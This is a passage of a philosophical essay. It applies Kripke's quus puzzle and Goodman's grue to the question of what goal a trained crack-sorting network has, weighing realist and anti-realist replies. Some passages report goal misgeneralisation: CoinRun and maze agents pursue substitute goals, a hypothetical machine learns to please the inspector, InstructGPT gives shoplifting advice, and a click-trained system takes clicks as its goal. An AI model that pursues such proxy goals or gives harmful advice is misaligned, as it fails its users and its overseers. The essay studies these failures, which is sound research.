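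Kripke's puzzle doesn't predict that accuracy will collapse on long sums. The sceptic could raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly at every length tested. A model can get long sums wrong because it adds badly or because it has learned another function. The scores count only correct answers, so they can't show whether the wrong ones follow a rule.

The third row favours the explanation that the models add badly. Marking each digit's position in its number gives a model information about which digits belong together, but none about how to carry. The large improvement is what we would expect if the model had been losing track of the columns, and is hard to explain if it had learned to compute a different function after 20 digits. Barman and colleagues note that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

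The boundary in these experiments is also not arbitrary, because it falls where the training data stopped, as it might for any learner that had never needed to handle longer numbers. This is the main way real networks resemble C*, and it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on them. But, as with the sorting machine's camera, the two explanations call for different remedies. A better way to represent position would help a model that loses track of columns, but it wouldn't correct a quus-like goal.

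### What the sorting machine would probably do

On this evidence, the engineers have little reason to expect C*. Networks have learned goals with switches when the data contained examples from both sides of the boundary. Where the data covered only one side, the studies found simple substitutes, broad spillovers or a loss of accuracy. None found a network that reliably reversed its behaviour at a point the training data hadn't set. The studies weren't a thorough search for such a network, and they would have missed a reversal that nobody triggered. Still, if a long cracked part stays on the belt, the first explanation to check is that the machine can't recognise cracks in pictures of long parts.

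H is a much more realistic worry, although the evidence for it is less direct. In CoinRun and the mazes, the substitute goal was a feature of the environment, such as a direction or a colour, rather than the opinion of whoever gave the rewards. A possible example involving raters is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give informative answers whatever the question, because few of its training questions were harmful. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the advice to a refusal, in which case the model was doing what they would have rewarded. Shah and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

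When engineers know which simple rival to look for, they seem to need to change only a fairly small share of the training data to counter it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In the factory, 2% would be 200 parts with cracks too fine for the inspector to see, labelled with the help of an X-ray.

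That figure may not carry over, because the effect of new examples depends on how they differ from the old ones. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Cracks only slightly too fine for the inspector to see might likewise have little effect, since a machine with goal H could fit those examples by acting as if the inspector's eyesight were a little better.

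## Which replies can do without metaphysical realism

Metaphysical realists can rule out C* by saying that being cracked is more natural than being cround, and would be even if intelligent life had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics regard such rankings as a projection of human concerns onto the world. These critics need another way to rule out C*.

Every reply so far holds something fixed, and replacing that thing with a grue-like counterpart would make the reply favour C* or quus. For each reply, the table gives such a replacement and a reason to reject that replacement without mentioning privileged properties.

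| Reply | What it holds fixed | Grue-like replacement | Reason to reject the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective naturalness | a privileged list of properties | a list with grue-like versions of mass and charge | none |
| Human standards | a community's vocabulary | a vocabulary with "cround" as a basic word | the designers don't speak that way |
| Natural latents | a choice of variables | two sensors that each report only whether a part is cround | the factory's cameras send something else |
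| Simplicity | a reference machine | a machine with a one-bit program for C* | real networks don't learn C* that easily |
| Dispositions | normal conditions | a camera that makes long cracked parts look sound and long sound parts look cracked | nobody wants to run the machine like that |
| Internal workings | a class of permitted mappings | mappings that treat "cround" and "long" as the network's variables | later layers may be unable to read "cround" |
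| Shared practice | a standard of "same answer" | a standard by which 5 agrees with 125 | people object when they get 5 |

Some of these reasons are physical facts. Suppose the network represents cracks along one direction in its internal states and length along another. "Cround" means "cracked XOR long", and no linear mapping can recover an XOR from those two directions, so if later layers read information linearly, they can't read "cround". In a network with one direction for "cround" and another for "long", the same layers could read "cround" but not "cracked". The engineers have to examine the network to find out which kind it is, and the words they use don't affect the result.

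Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents leaves open what makes one division of the observations into variables better than another. For any particular machine, the sensors settle this by sending some signals and not others. Wentworth's broader hypothesis, that very different minds will share our concepts, also requires most learners to divide up their surroundings roughly as we do. Perhaps they do, because a sensor usually occupies a small region and responds mostly to what is nearby. This explanation may be false of some learners, but it doesn't require a ranking of properties.

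Other reasons in the table concern people. Let two answers to a sum "quagree" if they are the same, or if the sum involves a number of 57 or more and one of the answers is 5. Someone who says that 68 + 57 is 5 then quagrees with everybody. But if a grocer owes a wholesaler $68 and $57 and pays $5, the wholesaler will complain, even though the payment quagrees with the bill. The complaint tells us that the wholesaler doesn't go by quagreement, which is what we need to know if we are asking what the wholesaler meant, though it doesn't make quagreement a worse standard in itself.

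### Two ways to rank candidates

Williams compares two theorists who both accept Lewis's account of reference but measure eligibility in different languages. Sandy's language has predicates for natural properties. Cate defines hers by reshuffling all the objects in the universe, as Putnam did with cats and cherries. Each of her predicates applies to an object if and only if Sandy's matching predicate applies to the object that replaces it. Sandy concludes that "cat" refers to cats, and Cate concludes that it refers to something else. But they agree about which situations make each sentence true.

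Cate's theory seems crazy, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Williams draws on Field, who asks three things of a theory of reference:

- It gives whole sentences reasonable truth conditions.
- It explains reference without taking meaning for granted.
- It fits how people ordinarily use words such as "refers".

Both theories meet the first two requirements, but only Sandy's meets the third. Field thinks the third matters less, because Cate's theory also describes a real relation between words and things. On this view, the choice between the two theories is a matter of convention.

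Williams adds that some conventions are better than others. A country could require everyone to drive on the left until midday and on the right afterwards. This would prevent collisions if everyone followed it, but a driver whose watch had stopped could cause one. Williams calls a choice shallowly conventional if one option is clearly better, as keeping to one side all day is here, and deeply conventional if the options are about equally good, as left and right are.

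The midday rule, under which drivers keep left in the morning and right in the afternoon, has the same structure as grue. It stays dangerous even if drivers have a single word, "reft", for the side they should be on. They can then state the rule as "keep reft", but a driver whose watch stopped in the morning will still drive into oncoming traffic in the afternoon.

Cate's theory doesn't make anyone crash, but Williams suggests that it is worse because it is more complicated and makes ordinary people's explanations more complicated too. When someone says that a ball fell because it was pushed, Cate has to interpret this as being about reshuffled counterparts of the ball and the pushing. But Cate could measure complexity in the permuted language, where Sandy's theory is the complicated one. Williams can break this tie by accepting Sider's view that people ought to think in terms that match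 the world's structure. Otherwise, he is prepared to accept that the choice is deeply conventional.

The choice between C and C* is harder to treat as a convention. Suppose Cate now measures goals in a language with "cround" and concludes that the machine's goal is C*, while Sandy thinks it is C. If they predict different treatment of long parts, their disagreement is factual, and watching the machine handle one long part could settle it.

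Now suppose both theorists know everything the machine would do, including with a better camera, and it would always remove exactly the cracked parts. Cate can still say its goal is C*, but only by adding that it gets every long part wrong. Both theorists can see that this counts against her reading, because the number of mistakes is the same in either language.

But counting mistakes doesn't always favour the ordinary goal. If a shadow makes the machine remove some sound parts, Sandy and Cate could agree about everything it would do and still disagree about whether that is a mistake. Without a privileged ranking, which of them is right looks like a matter of convention. The engineers have a practical reason to call it a mistake, because they want to fix the behaviour.

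### Why natural properties should matter

Sandy's best defence was that people ought to think in terms of natural properties. In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Dasgupta argues that realists can't explain why people ought to do this, and suggests returning to Goodman's view of the world as "a structureless mess onto which we project our own categorizations".

*Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (Dasgupta 2025) illustrates the problem with two teams of geologists. One team reports that all emeralds are green. The other studies "gremeralds" (emeralds first observed before 2050 and sapphires not observed before then) and reports that all gremeralds are grue. This is true if emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, so any fault in the report must lie in its concepts.

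People's preferences sometimes determine which concepts are right. Football referees now judge whether an attacker is closer to the goal than the second-last opponent, but the 1866 offside rule used the third-last. Today's rule is the right one to apply because people prefer the game it produces. A realist thinks "green" is right for geologists in a stronger sense that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

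Dasgupta then imagines the Gruesters, who think in terms of grue. The realist tells them that green is natural and grue isn't. The Gruesters can answer that grue is "gratural" and green isn't, where being gratural is another property that properties can have. The realist adds that it is right to think in natural terms. The Gruesters agree, but they care about what is "gright", and it is gright to think in gratural terms. None of these claims depends on anyone's opinion, so the two sides seem to be in the same position.

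The realist could say that naturalness matters more than graturalness because it has some further property, but graturalness will have a counterpart of that property, and the problem repeats. Dasgupta concludes that the realist must eventually posit a basic normative fact that naturalness matters, and he doesn't believe in such facts. The realist could also say that green corresponds to a special entity, a universal, and grue doesn't. Dasgupta compares the universal to an appendage. Even if green has one and grue doesn't, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to think in terms of green.

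*Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) applies the same argument to Lewis's theory of reference. Reference favours natural properties, but there is also "shmeference", which favours grue-like ones, so a realist needs to say what is special about reference. Sider accepts that realism needs natural properties to have objective value. He also accepts that realists can't secure this by defining "ought" so that people ought to use natural properties, because the Gruesters could define their own word in the same way.

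He replies that an alternative meaning doesn't always threaten objectivity, but it can. Some bars serve a drink made with sour apple liqueur and call it a martini. We could have given "martini" a stricter meaning that would have done the same job, and neither meaning is more natural. So whether the drink is a martini isn't an objective matter.

Suppose Mars contains a single atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" meant lithium-minus, "There is lithium on Mars" would be false. But it is still objectively true that there is lithium on Mars, and Sider thinks this is because lithium-minus is so unnatural.

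On his account, a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under another meaning that does the same job and is just as natural. He assumes that a full account of "ought" would mention natural properties. A full account of the Gruesters' counterpart of "ought" would then mention grue-like properties instead, so the counterpart would be less natural and wouldn't threaten the objectivity of "scientists ought to aim for laws".

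This reply fails the redescription test, because the Gruesters can define their own version of objectivity in terms of graturalness. Sider responds that this changes the subject. He wants to show that someone who is already a realist can reasonably resist the argument, not to convert Dasgupta or anyone undecided, and he seems to succeed. As he points out, the argument doesn't directly attack the claim that green is more natural than grue. But his reply gives someone still deciding whether to be a realist no reason that a Gruester couldn't copy.

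Dasgupta's own view also has difficulties. He argues that if the world has no privileged divisions, it has no privileged line between thinkers and everything else. We can still say that a crack doesn't depend on us, but only given where we happen to draw that line. Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, argues that anti-realists face a challenge much like the one Dasgupta sets for realists. The engineers can at least easily explain why they care about "cracked" and not "cround", since cracked parts break and customers complain about broken parts whatever anyone calls them.

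### What would have happened

Dispositions may not avoid this dispute. If the machine would remove a long cracked part, it would do so whether the engineers say "cracked" or "cround". But what a machine would do depends on the laws of nature, and Lewis used natural properties to explain those laws.

On Lewis's account, the laws of nature belong to the theory that best combines simplicity with information about everything that ever happens. Williams points out that this requires a privileged vocabulary, since an invented term can make any theory as short as Scorzato's "Ξ = 0". Lewis prevents this by measuring a theory's simplicity in the language of perfectly natural properties, which he also uses to measure eligibility.

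Suppose the factory closes before any long part arrives, and nobody ever shows such a machine a picture of one. Ordinary electronics fits everything that ever happens, but so does a rival theory that is identical except that the network's output reverses when it receives a picture of a part at least 57 cm long. Lewis can say that ordinary electronics gives the laws because it is simpler in the privileged language. But then the machine's disposition to remove long cracked parts depends on natural properties, so dispositionalism hasn't replaced them. The same problem affects accounts of shared practice that rely on how people *would* correct a mistake.

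One reply treats laws, or dispositions themselves, as basic features of the world instead of summaries of events. The disposition is then a fact that speakers of any language can state, and it doesn't require a ranking of properties. It does require facts about what would happen that go beyond everything that does happen, and some people will find these just as suspicious as the ranking. Sider says that Dasgupta's argument works equally well against realism about laws. However, that argument is about why anyone *ought* to theorise in terms of laws, and a dispositionalist needs to claim only that the machine would remove the part.

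Another reply lets the laws depend on human standards of simplicity. By those standards, it is true that the machine would have removed a long cracked part, though the Gruesters might reach a different conclusion by theirs. That is odd, but it applies only to cases that never arise. Once the machine receives a long part, any acceptable theory has to fit what it does.

Azzouni (2017), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and its Implications for Metaphysics*, rejects dispositionalism, largely accepting Kripke's case against finding the rule in a person's dispositions. Azzouni also rejects Lewis's alternative, arguing that natural properties neither solve the problem nor are needed to solve it. On this view, rule-following depends on how well a person's practices work in dealing with the world. For example, a Robinson Crusoe might count his food to predict how many days it will last. If his dispositions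 change over time so that these predictions succeed more and more often, he can follow a rule even with no community to correct him.

Success passes the redescription test, because a Crusoe who miscounts his coconuts will go hungry whatever he calls his method. But if he never has as many as 57, counting and Kripke's "quounting" work equally well. We could say that he would adjust his method if it failed on a larger heap, but this is again a claim about what would happen. Azzouni accepts that some meaningful sentences don't correspond to any facts, and perhaps "Crusoe was counting, not quounting" is one of them.

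The proposal also fits some machines better than others. A sorting machine keeps learning from its failures if engineers retrain it on parts that broke in use, but it stops learning from them once its weights are fixed.

### Predicting a physical network

A network's circuits determine what it does with a long part, whether or not being cracked is a natural property. The network can therefore sort the part without a solution to Goodman's riddle.

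The engineers, however, have to find out what the network's bias is. They may have trained hundreds of networks and seen that weights on unused inputs stay small. Their results fit the hypothesis that these weights always stay small, but also the hypothesis that they do so only until next March. Similarly, the behavior of every chip so far fits both "stored weights stay the same" and "stored weights stay the same until next March and then change sign". People with a grue-like word for the value of a weight would say that a weight stayed the same when it changed sign.

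Experiments on bias therefore don't answer Goodman's question, but they let the engineers replace an unusual assumption with an ordinary one. Instead of assuming that goals involving "cracked" are more likely than goals involving "cround", they can assume that chips, cameras and training procedures will keep working as they have so far. They already assume this about the motor whenever they start the conveyor belt. This assumption doesn't involve honesty or wellbeing, so nobody has to define those in terms of physics.

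A realist can reply that the engineers are still relying on real similarity. Twenty trained machines are good evidence about the twenty-first only if it resembles them in the right respects. If all respects counted equally, the evidence would support any prediction. The realist can make the same point about the other replies, since each ultimately relies on cameras, networks or people continuing to behave as they have.

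The anti-realist answers that we can rely on a standard without claiming that the world privileges it. A referee can apply today's offside rule without thinking that the players of 1866 were mistaken about anything. According to Sider, Dasgupta is happy with explanations like Goodman's, on which people ought to predict with "green" because of facts about people.

Football is an imperfect comparison, because a cracked part left on the belt would show that the engineers were wrong, while no match could refute the offside rule. But an anti-realist can agree that the machine's behaviour, not anyone's vocabulary, determines whether a prediction about it comes true. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether one vocabulary for making predictions is also objectively better than the others.

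Past predictive success can't show that our words match natural properties, though realists might argue that our predictions could hardly have succeeded so often otherwise. Predictions with "grue" would have succeeded just as often, and no instrument detects naturalness directly. If green is natural, that may help explain why predictions with "green" go on succeeding. But to use that explanation, the engineers would first have to know which properties are natural, and they have only the same past evidence.

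### Verdicts on the four questions

Realism matters most for explaining what makes C the machine's goal. We can rule out C* without realism if the machine would sort long parts correctly, nothing in it represents length, and a goal can involve only what the machine represents. But these conditions don't determine which of the machine's outputs are mistakes. Realists, and philosophers who take facts about goals as basic, can say that the answer doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Everyone else should probably accept that it depends partly on why they are asking, for example on whether they want to repair the machine. The realist's answer may also be unwelcome, since by Lewis's measure the system trained on users' clicks would probably have clicks as its goal, not wellbeing.

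We can explain why training produces a machine that acts on C without realism about natural properties. The causes are things like the sensors, the starting weights and the way training adjusts them. Someone who explains causes in terms of laws, and accepts Lewis's account of laws, will think this explanation ultimately depends on natural properties. Engineers could still test the explanation by changing the sensors, without settling whether that is true.

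To justify expecting the machine to act on C, we need a standard for which regularities to project, but we don't need to think that the world privileges it. Sider sketches a view on which people ought to look for simple generalisations about natural properties because they live in a world where many of these are true. An anti-realist could similarly say that the engineers' expectations are justified if their way of predicting is reliable, even if they can't prove it. A realist may ask what makes the next prediction a case of the *same* way of predicting. The anti-realist will again rely on human standards of similarity. Neither these standards nor realism will persuade a Gruester.

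Realism matters least in explaining why the designers meant C. They meant C because they would all extend the same examples in the same way, and would correct anyone who kept long cracked parts. These standards are merely human, but that is no objection, since the question is about what some humans meant. If their practice leaves a case open, such as a cracked coating on sound steel, they can decide how to treat it.

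This is less satisfactory if the designers want the machine to do what is good, and mean by "good" something they could all be wrong about. Moral reference magnets would make it possible for them all to be wrong. So would Williams's account of moral terms, which doesn't rank properties by naturalness.
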